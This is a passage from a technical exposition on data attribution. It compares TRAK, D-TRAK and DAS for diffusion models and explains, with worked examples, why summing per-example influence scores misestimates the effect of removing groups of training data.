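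$$L_{\text{simple}}(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2.$$

Here xₜ is the image x with random noise ε added at level t, and ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the model's prediction of that noise. 𝔼 is the average over noise levels and random noise. Zheng and colleagues approximated it with 10 or 100 evenly spaced levels out of 1,000, using one random noise sample at each level. The gradient of this average replaces ∇f for every training image and for the generated image. The residual weight in TRAK comes from the derivative of the training loss with respect to f. When f is the loss itself, this derivative is 1 for every image, so the weight disappears.

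This step also removes the connection to logistic regression. In the classifier, the loss is a curved function of f, and R measures that curvature. If f is the loss itself, the loss is linear in f and R is zero. We can still invert ΦᵀΦ if we regularise it, but it is no longer the curvature matrix of the linearised model. Park and colleagues had warned against choosing the loss as f because that linearises too much of the model.

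In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) identify the matrix as the empirical Fisher, an average of products of loss gradients. Another common approximation linearises the noise prediction but keeps the squared error as it is. The empirical Fisher equals the true curvature matrix only under a stricter condition than that approximation requires. An image whose loss gradient is zero contributes nothing to the empirical Fisher, even if it strongly constrains the parameters.

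### D-TRAK's change of gradient

Zheng and colleagues then found, by their own account fortuitously, that TRAK worked better with the gradient of a different function. Their usual choice for D-TRAK is the average squared length of the predicted noise:

$$L_{\text{square}}(x;\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2.$$

This function doesn't measure whether the prediction is right. D-TRAK uses the function's gradients for both the training images and the generated image, and otherwise keeps TRAK's formula. The LDS tests still measure how well the summed scores predict the ordinary training loss, and in those tests this function's gradients predict changes in the loss better than the loss's own gradients do.

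The table gives the LDS for newly generated pictures. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ArtBench-5, which contains 12,500 paintings in five styles. Both methods used a single trained model, without averaging.

| Data set | Noise levels | TRAK | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| ArtBench-5 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| ArtBench-5 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

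D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK is largest with few noise levels, and D-TRAK with 10 levels beat TRAK with 100. Part of the advantage depends on the version of the model used, since D-TRAK worked best on the final parameters, while TRAK often did better on parameters saved earlier in training. On a smaller set of paintings, TRAK roughly matched D-TRAK when Zheng and colleagues gave it the best saved version and all 1,000 noise levels. Finding that version requires repeating the attribution many times, and someone tracing a picture may have only the final model.

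Zheng and colleagues also removed the 1,000 training images with the highest scores, retrained the model, and generated the pictures again from the same random seeds. For a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, the median CLIP similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.881 with D-TRAK scores and 0.943 with TRAK scores. A lower similarity means the removed images mattered more.

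Why the substitution works is unclear. The gradients of the two functions at a single noise level and noise sample are

$$\nabla L_{\text{simple}}=2(\varepsilon_\theta-\varepsilon)^{\top}\nabla\varepsilon_\theta,\qquad \nabla L_{\text{square}}=2\,\varepsilon_\theta^{\top}\nabla\varepsilon_\theta.$$

The gradient of the training loss and the gradient used by D-TRAK both contain ∇ε_θ, which describes how the model's prediction depends on its parameters. The training loss multiplies ∇ε_θ by the prediction error, while D-TRAK multiplies it by the prediction itself. Zheng and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's version retains more of the information in ∇ε_θ. They tested mixtures of the prediction and the true noise, from the prediction alone to the true noise alone. The ordinary training loss, in the middle of this range, had the lowest LDS, and the scores rose towards both ends. Avoiding the prediction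 error seems to matter more than choosing a particular replacement for it.

Some substitutes did worse than the training loss. On the two-class data with 100 noise levels, the LDS for generated pictures was 0.12 with the training loss, 0.23 with the squared length of the predicted noise, and 0.08 with its largest entry. The gradient of the ELBO, which weights the noise levels differently, gave 0.04. Zheng and colleagues call their choice theoretically unjustified, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call such substitutions theoretically incorrect. The case for D-TRAK therefore rests on its test results, most of which measure the training loss on random subsets. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper, uses the same evaluation.

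### How DAS compares two models

*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) argues that a change in loss is the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose the true noise has just two entries, (2, 2). The full model predicts (3, 2), and a model retrained without one image predicts (2, 3). Both predictions have a squared error of 1, so the loss doesn't change. Both also have a squared length of 13, so the function that D-TRAK uses doesn't change either. But the squared distance between the two predictions is 2, so the model's output did change.

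The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) estimates this distance, averaged over noise levels and random noise. Lin and colleagues linearise the model's noise prediction instead of its loss, then use the same one-step formula as TRAK to estimate how the parameters change without the image. The practical version is

$$\tau^{\text{DAS}}_i(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\bar g(x)^{\top}(\bar G^{\top}\bar G)^{-1}\bar g(x_i)\,\bar r_i}{1-\bar g(x_i)^{\top}(\bar G^{\top}\bar G)^{-1}\bar g(x_i)}\right\rVert^{2}.$$

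Here ḡ is the gradient of the noise prediction averaged over noise levels, Ḡ contains these gradients for all training images, and r̄ᵢ is the average prediction error on training image xᵢ. DAS keeps the leverage denominator that TRAK drops. For large models, it also projects the gradients to fewer dimensions.

To test the argument, Lin and colleagues generated 60 pictures, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained, and generated the pictures again. The change in each picture correlated more strongly with the change in the noise predictions (0.485) than with the change in loss (0.257). In the LDS tests on generated CIFAR-10 pictures with 100 noise levels, DAS scored 0.24 and D-TRAK scored 0.16. On ArtBench-5, DAS scored 0.33 and D-TRAK scored 0.24. The CIFAR-10 tests used only one random seed per subset, which probably lowered all the scores. DAS changes the output function, restores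 the denominator and squares the result, and these comparisons don't measure how much each change contributes.

Squaring also removes the sign. A TRAK score can be negative if a training image made the model worse at accounting for a picture, but a DAS score measures only how much the image changed the prediction, so an image that helped and one that hurt can receive the same score. Later work still compares predictions directly. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* derives a gradient score from a local difference between models, then trains the diffusion model's internal representations to reproduce it.

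### Errors that exist before any scores are added

When a summed estimate for the horse photographs is wrong, some of the error comes from the individual scores. Let E_S be the real effect of removing group S, eᵢ the real effect of removing only example i, and τᵢ its estimated score, all in the same units. Then

$$E_S-\sum_{i\in S}\tau_i=\Big(E_S-\sum_{i\in S}e_i\Big)+\sum_{i\in S}(e_i-\tau_i).$$

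The first term on the right is the interaction, which would remain even if every per-example score were exact. The second is the total error of the individual scores. Suppose that removing all the horse photographs has an effect of 10, the true effects of removing each one alone add up to 4, and their TRAK scores add up to 3. The estimate is then 7 too low, with 6 due to the interaction and 1 due to errors in the individual scores.

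Linearisation, projection, thresholding, a poor curvature matrix and noise from random seeds all contribute to the second term. Some of these errors shrink relative to the total effect when we add up many scores. If the errors on 5,000 photographs are independent and average zero, their sum is only about 71 times the size of a typical single error, while 5,000 equal effects add up to 5,000 times one effect. Errors that push every score in the same direction don't cancel. For example, if projection halves all the scores, it also halves their sum.

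Separating the two terms would require measuring the real effect of removing each photograph. For one CIFAR-10 class, that means training 5,001 models, and many more to average out the seed noise. Comparing summed TRAK scores with LOGO retraining therefore measures both kinds of error together. The equation doesn't apply directly to D-TRAK and DAS, because their scores aren't in units of a change in loss or ELBO. Their rankings of groups can still agree with retraining, but the size of the gap between a sum of their scores and the real effect has no clear meaning.

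## Why the sum of per-example scores is not the effect of the group

Even perfectly accurate per-example scores can add up to the wrong total for a group. This happens because one step in deriving the influence function introduces little error for a single example but can introduce a large error for many. TRAK's formula has the same form, so it has the same problem.

Suppose that we remove a group S gradually by lowering the weight of its members in the training loss from 1 to 1 − t. At t = 0 we have the full data, and at t = 1 the group is gone. Let θ(t) stand for the best parameters at each stage. At a minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero, so

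$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta(t)) \;=\; t\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta(t)).$$

Differentiating both sides at t = 0 gives nHθ′(0) on the left and the sum of the members' gradients on the right. The quantity f therefore starts to change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(\theta(t))\Big|_{t=0}=\frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta).$$

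Each term in the last sum is the influence estimate for one example, so the slope for the group is exactly the sum of its members' slopes. The error comes from extending this slope in a straight line to t = 1. The slope is computed for a model trained with the whole group, and the same matrix H is applied to every member. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that additivity comes from this approximation, and that the real effect of retraining isn't additive.

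Park and colleagues note that Shapley values and datamodels are additive by assumption, while influence functions are additive because they use a linear approximation.

### Ninety identical points

Fitting an average is the simplest case of least squares. If 90 of 100 numbers are 1 and the other 10 are 0, the average is 0.9 and each number has a leverage h of 0.01. The influence formula estimates that removing a single 1 lowers the average by 0.001, which we will call one unit.

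Actually removing a single 1 lowers the average by 1.01 units. Removing all 90 leaves only zeros, so the average falls by 0.9, or 900 units, but the 90 influence estimates add up to only 90 units.

| Copies removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single removals | True effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 90.9 | 900 |

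The same pattern holds for k identical points in any least-squares problem. Let x be the input of the repeated point and A the total curvature matrix, which is n times H. Removing the copies subtracts kxxᵀ from A, and a short calculation gives

$$(A-k\,xx^{\top})^{-1}x=\frac{A^{-1}x}{1-kh},\qquad h=x^{\top}A^{-1}x.$$

The summed influence is therefore k units, the sum of exact single removals is k/(1 − h), and the true effect is k/(1 − kh). Together, the copies provide a fraction kh of the resistance in their direction. Removing 90 copies with h = 0.01 leaves a tenth of that resistance, so the parameters move ten times as far as the summed influence predicts. As kh approaches 1, the rest of the data constrains that direction less and less, and the effect grows without limit.

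The result is exact for least squares because the loss is quadratic, so one Newton step using the curvature of the remaining data reaches the new minimum. Koh and colleagues derive the same factor as an approximation for models such as logistic regression. They also show that regularisation limits it. A penalty of strength λ on large parameters adds curvature that remains when the data is removed, so the factor can't exceed 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature in the training data.

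The leverage denominator in TRAK's full formula can't correct the sum. It raises the sum only from 90 units to 90.9, while the effect of removing all 90 copies is 900, because each copy's score is computed with the other 89 still present.

No other fixed score per copy would work either. For the total to be right, each copy would need a score of 1.01 if we remove one copy, 2 if we remove 50, and 10 if we remove all 90. Scores that give the right total for one group will give the wrong total for parts of that group.

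The sum of leverage-corrected scores can still approximate a group's effect well when the group's members have little in common. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, sum these scores and prove that the total stays close to a Newton step for the whole group if no two examples overlap much. In least squares, the overlap between two examples is the size of xᵢᵀA⁻¹xⱼ. For random data with d parameters, the overlap is typically smaller than the leverage by a factor of about √d, or 100 if d is 10,000. For identical points, it equals the leverage. In the example with 100 numbers, the guarantee covers the removal of at most 49.

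The same difficulty can arise between groups. Suppose two owners each hold 45 of the 1s. Removing either owner's numbers lowers the average by about 82 units, and removing both lowers it by 900. LOGO retraining correctly measures the effect of removing one owner, but two owners with the same material will each appear to matter little. Paying owners in proportion to those effects would underpay both relative to a third owner whose material is unique.

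### Removing data and adding data

Some papers consider removing data and criticise summed scores for counting near-duplicates too little. Others consider adding data and criticise summed scores for counting near-duplicates too much. Both criticisms can be right, because they concern different changes to the training data.

Suppose we begin with the ten 0s and add the ninety 1s. The influence formula now estimates that each 1 raises the average by 0.1, so the 90 estimates add up to 9. The true increase is again 0.9. The summed estimate is therefore ten times too large, whereas it was ten times too small when we removed the same 90 numbers.

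The difference arises because the slope changes along the path from t = 0 to t = 1. The average falls at a rate of 0.09 at the start, when all the 1s are present, and at a rate of 9 near the end, when their weight is almost zero. Removal estimates use the slope at the start, and addition estimates use the slope at the end. In general, adding k identical points to a least-squares problem has a true effect of k/(1 + kh) units, where h is now the leverage calculated from the data before the addition.

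Heo and colleagues write that two near-duplicates each look highly influential, although adding both does little more than adding one. Koh and colleagues likewise note that the underestimation they found becomes overestimation when data is added. TRAK, D-TRAK and LOGO retraining all concern removing data, so for them redundancy usually makes the sum of the scores smaller than the group's effect.

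Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, find a similar asymmetry when they measure uncertainty instead of loss. They model the network's output at a test input as uncertain and measure how much a group of examples reduces that uncertainty. When the group is the only training data, its value has diminishing returns as examples are added. This property does not hold when they instead remove the group from the full data and measure how much the uncertainty increases. The two measures agree to leading order when the observations are very noisy. Removal and addition also agree in the least-squares example when kh is small, because each group then provides only a small part of the information used to fit the model.

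Summed removal effects can also be too large. If a model needs two photographs together to learn something, removing either one destroys the whole effect, so the sum counts it twice. A coherent group can contain both complements like these and substitutes, such as near-duplicates.

### When the members differ

The photographs in a class are similar but not identical, so removing them reduces the curvature by different amounts in different directions. If the group provides a share s of the curvature in one direction, the true change along that direction is 1/(1 − s) times the estimate, at least for a quadratic loss. The sum of the scores is therefore too small when s is nearly the same in every direction, and it can have the wrong sign when s varies.

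Suppose a group's summed score is −2, made up of +3 from one direction and −5 from another. If the group provides 80% of the curvature in the first direction and none in the second, the true contributions are +15 and −5, so the group's real effect is +10 rather than −2.

Koh and colleagues constructed such a case with 120 artificial data points in 60 dimensions. They searched for pairs of points whose removal would move the parameters in a very different direction from the estimate, then built a test point for which the estimates and the Newton steps barely correlated and sometimes had opposite signs. Because they chose the pairs to make the method fail, the experiment shows that sign errors are possible, but not how common they are.

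Whether summed scores rank groups correctly depends on how similar the groups' correction factors are. Suppose groups A and B have summed scores of 60 and 40. If both must be multiplied by 2, the ranking and the shares are right even though both totals are half of what they should be. If A must be multiplied by 1.25 and B by 5, the true effects are 75 and 200, and the ranking is wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this argument for individual examples to explain why influence functions often rank groups well while underestimating their effects: if most examples need about the same factor, the estimates stay proportional to the truth. For classes of photographs, the factor should be smaller when other classes provide similar information. It should therefore be smaller for the deer in CIFAR-10, since many other brown animals remain after the deer are removed, than for the white horses, since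 no other class contains them.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) calculates how quickly the error grows with k, the number of removed examples, for logistic regression on random Gaussian data. If k is much larger than the number of parameters, the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step grows as k^1.5 for a typical random group and as k² for the worst possible group. Doubling k therefore multiplies the gap by about 2.8 for a random group and 4 for the worst one. The k² rate fits the case of identical points, where the gap is roughly k²h while kh is small.

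For the worst groups, the Newton step's error also grows as k², so updating the curvature matrix may not be enough. The theorem assumes that k is much smaller than √n, which is about 224 for CIFAR-10, so it does not cover a class of 5,000 images.

### Curvature in the quantity being measured

The estimate also treats f as linear, which adds a separate error even if the predicted change in the parameters is exact. Suppose f is the test loss ½e², where e is the model's prediction error, currently 1. Ten training examples each change e by 0.1, and these changes add up exactly.

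If the examples are helpful, removing them raises e from 1 to 2, so the loss rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The ten influence estimates add up to a rise of only 1. If the examples are harmful, such as mislabelled photographs, removing them lowers e from 1 to 0, and the loss falls by 0.5. The estimates add up to a fall of 1, which is impossible because the loss started at 0.5 and cannot be negative.

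When a group is harmful, this error and the error from changing curvature have opposite signs. Removing the group lowers the curvature of the training loss, so the parameters move further than predicted, but the curve in f makes the improvement smaller than predicted. Accordingly, Koh and colleagues find that the sum reliably underestimates the real effect on test loss only if removing the group raises that loss.

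The missing amount comes partly from pairs of examples. If two removals change e by a and b, squaring their total produces a term in ab that neither individual score contains. In Heo and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression, when two inputs are similar in the relevant sense, this term is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. A coherent group that is also a class therefore tends to contain many positive pairs, and their number grows with the square of the group's size. Methods that correct the sum can include these terms.

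### Features that would change

In the least-squares examples, removing data changes only the weights on a fixed set of inputs. A neural network also learns which features to use, and TRAK's linearised version of the network keeps the features learned from the full data.

Koh and colleagues had to make a similar assumption even for logistic regression. For a data set about whether chemicals cause diseases, they used all the data to select 328 useful features, then kept those features fixed whenever they removed a group. They acknowledge that removing a group could change which features are selected.

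The direction of this error is unpredictable. Without horse photographs, a network may learn to recognise legs from deer and dogs, which would make the loss smaller than the estimate. It may also fail to learn a feature that helped the original network recognise deer, which would make the loss larger. Correcting the curvature matrix doesn't make the direction predictable, because the corrected matrix also comes from the original model. The error is probably small for one photograph and larger for a class, since a single photograph rarely determines whether a network learns a feature.

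### Members with opposite effects

A sum near zero can mean either that every member has little effect or that large positive and negative contributions cancel. Choi and colleagues found clusters with opposing effects even in random groups. Each group contained 10% of a dataset of handwritten digits, and they split it into two clusters according to the members' estimated effects on the model. In one group that they show in detail, the clusters had opposite effects on the test loss for several of the ten digits.

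If the effects really add up, a group whose scores cancel has a true effect near zero. But cancellation makes the total sensitive to small errors in the scores. Suppose half of a group contributes +100 and the other half −98. If the true contribution of the first half is 10% larger, the total changes from 2 to 12.

Choi and colleagues measure the spread of the scores within a group as half their variance. Across random groups of equal size, a larger spread tended to go with a larger error in the sum. They stress that the spread doesn't bound the error. For instance, the scores of the 90 identical 1s have no spread, but their sum is wrong by a factor of ten.

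It may help to report the positive and negative parts of a group's score separately. A single total would not distinguish an artist whose works contribute +100 and −98 from one whose works all score close to zero.

### Bias and noise in a sum of thousands

The scores from real methods also contain errors. In a sum over m examples, a bias b shared by every score grows to mb, while independent noise of typical size σ grows only to about σ√m, or about 71σ for a class of 5,000 photographs.

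The bias and the noise in the sum are equal when b is only 1.4% of σ. Nobody could notice a bias this small in individual scores. Averaging over more random seeds reduces the noise but leaves the bias, so a method that improves on single examples through such averaging may hardly improve on large groups.

The errors in the scores are also unlikely to be fully independent. The gradient of the generated picture enters every score, so an error in it affects all 5,000 terms. Members of a coherent group tend to have similar gradients and therefore similar errors. A correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two members raises the noise in the sum from about 71σ to about 505σ.

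If the bias is the same for every example and all groups have the same size, it changes the groups' totals but not their order. If one group has ten times as many members as another, its total includes ten times as much bias. An error that multiplies every score by the same positive number preserves both the ranking and each group's share of the total.

The errors in TRAK aren't that uniform, because random projection shrinks strong influences more than weak ones, as Tong and colleagues showed. Suppose one group contains a single example with an influence of 100, and another contains 50 examples with an influence of 1 each. If projection shrinks the strong influence to a hundredth and the weak ones to a tenth, and the weak ones keep the same sign, the totals change from 100 and 50 to 1 and 5, which puts the second group first.

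TRAK's soft threshold tends to do the opposite. Suppose that one class has 5,000 scores of 0.5, while another has 50 scores of 3 and zeros for the rest. Their sums are 2,500 and 150. A soft threshold of 1 reduces these to 0 and 100, so the class with a few strong examples now ranks higher. Park and colleagues choose the threshold by its LDS on random subsets, so it may not suit comparisons between classes.

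### Scores without a unit

An influence estimate for the loss is in units of loss, so a sum of 0.3 is a prediction that the loss will rise by 0.3. The prediction may be wrong, but an evaluator can compare it with the change in loss measured after retraining.

D-TRAK computes its scores from the gradient of a function that training never minimises, so they don't measure the contribution to training that is lost when we remove an image. If one artist's works have a summed D-TRAK score of 40 and another's have 20, removing the first artist's works wouldn't necessarily have twice the effect.

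Researchers could retrain a few models and fit a conversion factor from D-TRAK scores to changes in loss. A single factor would set the overall scale, but it couldn't correct the scores of groups that need different factors.

Adding up DAS scores creates another problem, because Lin and colleagues square each change in the predictions and so lose its direction. If two training images would change the prediction by equal amounts in opposite directions, removing both might leave it almost unchanged, yet their scores add up instead of cancelling. If 90 images each change the prediction by 0.01 in the same direction, and these changes add up exactly, the sum of their squares is 0.009, while the square of the combined change is 0.81. It would make more sense to score a group with DAS by adding up the changes and then squaring the total.

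### Sum, mean and maximum

Groups often differ in size, and which group ranks first can then depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose catalogue A has 1,000 images that score 0.1 each, B has 50 images that score 1 each, and C has 100 images, of which one scores 20 and the others score 0. A ranks first by sum, B by mean, and C by maximum.

| Catalogue | Images | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
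| A | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 20 |

A has the largest sum, B the largest mean and C the largest maximum. The sum and the mean rank the ten CIFAR-10 classes the same way because every class has 5,000 training images. An experiment on those classes therefore can't show whether the sum or the mean works better for catalogues of unequal size.

The sum of per-example scores is the natural estimate of the effect of removing a whole group, because it is the slope of that effect at the start of the removal. The sum tends to be higher for large groups, which is sometimes correct, since a large catalogue may have a large effect. However, bias in the scores also adds up in proportion to the group's size.

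The mean score describes a typical member, so it could help compare the quality of two suppliers. But an owner can raise a catalogue's mean by withdrawing its weakest works, even though this leaves the model with less training data. The sum has a practical advantage for payments, because an owner can't raise the total by splitting one catalogue into two.

The maximum score is useful for finding a single source, such as the one photograph that a picture closely copies. But it ignores the other examples in the group, and noise alone tends to make it higher for larger groups. If all the scores were noise of size σ, the largest of 50 would average about 2.2σ and the largest of 5,000 about 3.7σ.

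None of the three rules solves the problem of near-duplicates. For the 90 identical 1s, the removal scores sum to 90 units, and their mean and maximum are both 1 unit. The maximum does better when we add perfect substitutes, because the first copy provides the entire benefit. For removal, all three rules use scores calculated while the other copies were still in the data.

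## How far the sum is off in experiments on classifiers

Summing the scores of ninety identical numbers is wrong by a factor of ten, but real training data is more varied. In 2019, Koh and colleagues tested summed influence estimates on real data and found that the sums usually ranked groups correctly, even when the estimated effect sizes were far off. The models were logistic regressions with a penalty on large parameters. Such a model has exactly one best fit, so retraining gives the same result every time and seed noise doesn't affect the comparison.

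### Groups in logistic regression

The five data sets contained hospital records, emails for spam detection, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases, with between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples each. For each data set, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for the digits) containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing examples that would change the model together. Some groups contained examples with similar values of one feature. Others came from clusters of similar inputs or gradients, or from a single class. Only 100 groups were random samples of the whole training set. Most groups (1,200) consisted of examples with strongly positive or strongly negative influence on one of six test examples.

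Koh and colleagues retrained the model without each group and measured the change in the prediction for a test example, in the loss on that example, and in the loss on the removed examples. The Spearman correlation between estimated and real effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The estimates were often far from the real size of the effect, and most were too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

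The choice of groups probably made the ranking easier. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and many came from opposite extremes of influence. Ranking ten classes of equal size is harder, because the differences between them may be small.

Groups that arose naturally show better how well the sum would work in practice. In the dataset of sentences about chemicals and diseases, 28 simple rules supplied the labels, and Koh and colleagues treated the sentences labelled by each rule as a group. The summed estimates ranked the rules almost exactly as retraining did. A rule's influence depended on how many sentences it labelled, but not on how often it was right. Each rule could give only one of the two labels, so removing a rule that labelled many sentences changed the balance between the classes. In MultiNLI, where each group was the sentence pairs written by one of 380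 crowdworkers, the correlation with retraining was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86.

Most of the error came from using the curvature of the full data. On four data sets, Koh and colleagues also calculated a Newton step with the curvature of the remaining data. This step was close to the real effect, although less so for the hospital records.

They could prove the pattern only in special cases. One is the removal of copies of a single example, where the correction factor has an upper limit. Another is the loss on the removed examples. If I is the influence estimate and N is the effect calculated from the Newton step, then, apart from a higher-order term,

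$$I\;\le\;N\;\le\;\Big(1+\frac{3\sigma}{2\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda^2}\Big)\,I.$$

Here σ is the largest curvature in the training data and λ is the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty keeps the Newton effect close to the estimate. But if σ is ten times λ, the Newton effect can be anywhere from 1 to 66 times the estimate, a range wide enough for the estimates to rank groups wrongly. The penalties in the experiments were weak enough to allow a wide range, yet the real effects followed the estimates closely, so the theory doesn't explain why the ranking was so good.

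This guarantee does not hold in general for predictions on a test example. Besides the case with wrong signs, Koh and colleagues constructed a data set with repeated points on two perpendicular axes. They chose the points' distances from the origin so that the correction factor grew quickly on one axis and slowly on the other as they removed more copies. Groups with similar estimates then had very different effects, so the correlation between estimates and effects was low even though every estimate had the right sign.

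Later papers sometimes cite the work of Koh and colleagues as evidence that summed scores fail for groups. They found that the sums had large errors in magnitude but ranked groups well. They tested only convex models, whose loss has a single minimum, and left open whether either finding holds for neural networks.

### Linear predictors for neural networks

A sum can fail for a neural network because the per-example scores are poor or because the real effects don't add up. Datamodels help to separate these explanations, because they learn their scores from retrained models instead of calculating them from gradients. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from a list of which training images were present:

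$$g(S')=\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i.$$

The output was the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. A penalty on the weights θᵢ set many of them to zero. Without this penalty, formulas fitted to 300,000 models predicted worse than formulas fitted to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and real margins was above 0.99. This correlation was calculated across many test images together, and some images have a high margin whichever half the model trains on. A formula that used only each image's average margin would also get a high correlation. This helps explain why datamodels had an LDS of only 0.199 in Park and colleagues' comparison, which ranked subsets separately for each image and used far fewer models. But the strong linear relationship also appeared in the individual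 images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted.

Ilyas and colleagues then removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training data. Some sets contained the training images most similar to the test image, according to a pretrained network or gradient-based scores. Others contained the images with the most positive or most negative weights in the formula. The predicted and real effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96. On a set of satellite images, the figures were 0.94 and 0.90. The correlations were even higher when they analyzed each way of choosing the sets separately.

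This is good evidence that real effects in a neural network can nearly add up, even for related images. For about half of 300 test images, the formula also found 250 or fewer training images whose removal was predicted to make the classifier wrong. Retraining confirmed that removing the chosen images was enough for over 90% of the 300. However, the largest group removed was 2.6% of the training data, which is much smaller than a CIFAR-10 class, at 10%.

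### How much a linear formula can capture

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out what any such formula must leave out. Suppose that each training example enters the training set independently with probability p. The average output of the trained model then depends only on which examples are present. Harmonic analysis splits this dependence into a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, a term for each triple and so on. Let Bⱼ be the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that involve j examples. The best linear formula keeps the constant and the single-example terms, so its mean squared error is

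$$B_2+B_3+B_4+\cdots$$

Without a penalty, the best datamodel weight for each example is the average difference, over random training sets, between the model's outputs with and without that example.

Saunshi and colleagues estimated the error without fitting the formula, by training models on pairs of random training sets with different amounts of overlap. As the overlap shrinks, the similarity between the two models' outputs falls in a straight line if single-example effects dominate, but interactions between examples make it curve. The estimated error was below 10% of the total for almost half of 1,000 test examples.

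That total includes B₀, the square of the average output, so the fit may look better than it is. Suppose an image has an average margin of 10, and the choice of training data gives the margin a variance of 1. The total is then 101, so even if interactions caused all of the variance, the error would be only about 1% of the total. This may partly explain why the fit was best for examples that the models classified confidently, rightly or wrongly, and worse for those near the boundary between classes.

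Nor does a small average error over random training sets guarantee a small error for a particular group. Saunshi and colleagues bound the error for a group of m examples by

$$(1-p)^{-m/2}\sqrt{B_2+B_3+\cdots}.$$

With p = 0.5 and 20 examples, the first factor is already 1,024. Ilyas and colleagues saw nothing like this growth in their experiments, but Saunshi and colleagues show that it can happen with a simple rule. Suppose a network classifies a picture correctly only if at least 6 of 11 related photographs are in the training data, and each photograph is present with probability 0.9. Removing one photograph usually changes nothing, because enough of the others remain. On average, the 11 separate removals lower the probability of a correct answer by a total of about 0.015, whereas removing all 11 photographs together lowers it from almost 1 to 0.

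The choice of output can remove this failure. TRAK's output function for classifiers is the log-odds of the correct answer. If the probability of a correct answer rises along a smooth S-shaped curve as more related photographs are present, the log-odds can rise in a straight line. If they do, sums of effects on the log-odds are exact, while sums of effects on the probability may be far too small. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason datamodels work well with margins. But real networks need not follow such a curve, and the result doesn't automatically apply to the loss or ELBO of a diffusion model.

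### Searching for the most influential group

The sum does much worse when the task is to find the group whose removal would change a model the most. The usual shortcut is to score every example once and take those with the highest scores. Hu and colleagues, in their work on subset selection, show that this can fail even in linear regression with exact single-example effects. If eᵢ and eⱼ are the effects of removing examples i and j separately, removing both has the effect

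$$e_{\{i,j\}}=\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(e_i+e_j)+h_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}.$$

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the leverages, hᵢⱼ measures the overlap between the two inputs, and cᵢⱼ combines each example's input with the other's prediction error. If the overlap is zero, the formula reduces to eᵢ + eⱼ and the sum is exact. A large overlap makes the denominator smaller and can amplify the joint effect, as with duplicates. The other term in the numerator can be negative, so removing both examples may raise a prediction less than removing one of them, even when removing either one alone raises it.

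Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, give a case with realistic noise. They generated 1,000 points around x = 0 that follow a line with a slope of −1, and ten more points around x = 25 and y = 15. The fitted slope is 0.52 with all 1,010 points and −0.99 without the ten distant ones, so removing 1% of the data can reverse the trend. An analyst would wrongly conclude that it can't, whether they summed influence estimates or the exact effects of removing each point alone. Each method selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and the slope was still positive after removing them.

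We can see why by placing all ten distant points at the centre of their cluster, which gives a slope of 0.54. Each has a leverage of about 0.096, so together they supply 96% of the data's constraint on the fit in their direction. Removing one lowers the slope by 0.0065, because the other nine keep the line almost where it was. The ten individual effects add up to 0.065, but removing all ten points lowers the slope by 1.54. If one distant point remains, the slope is still positive, at about 0.14. With random noise, one of the ten may lie below the fitted line, and removing it alone would then make the slope steeper. Its score therefore has the wrong sign, and a method that relies on the scores will keep a point it needs to remove.

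Statisticians call this masking. Huang and colleagues overcame it in every test they ran by removing the highest-scoring example, refitting the model, calculating new scores and repeating. As the distant points disappear, the effect of removing each remaining one grows. Hu and colleagues found that the same approach beat scoring the examples only once for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits. It isn't guaranteed to find the most influential group, because it never reverses a choice, and the most influential single example, which it removes first, may not belong to that group.

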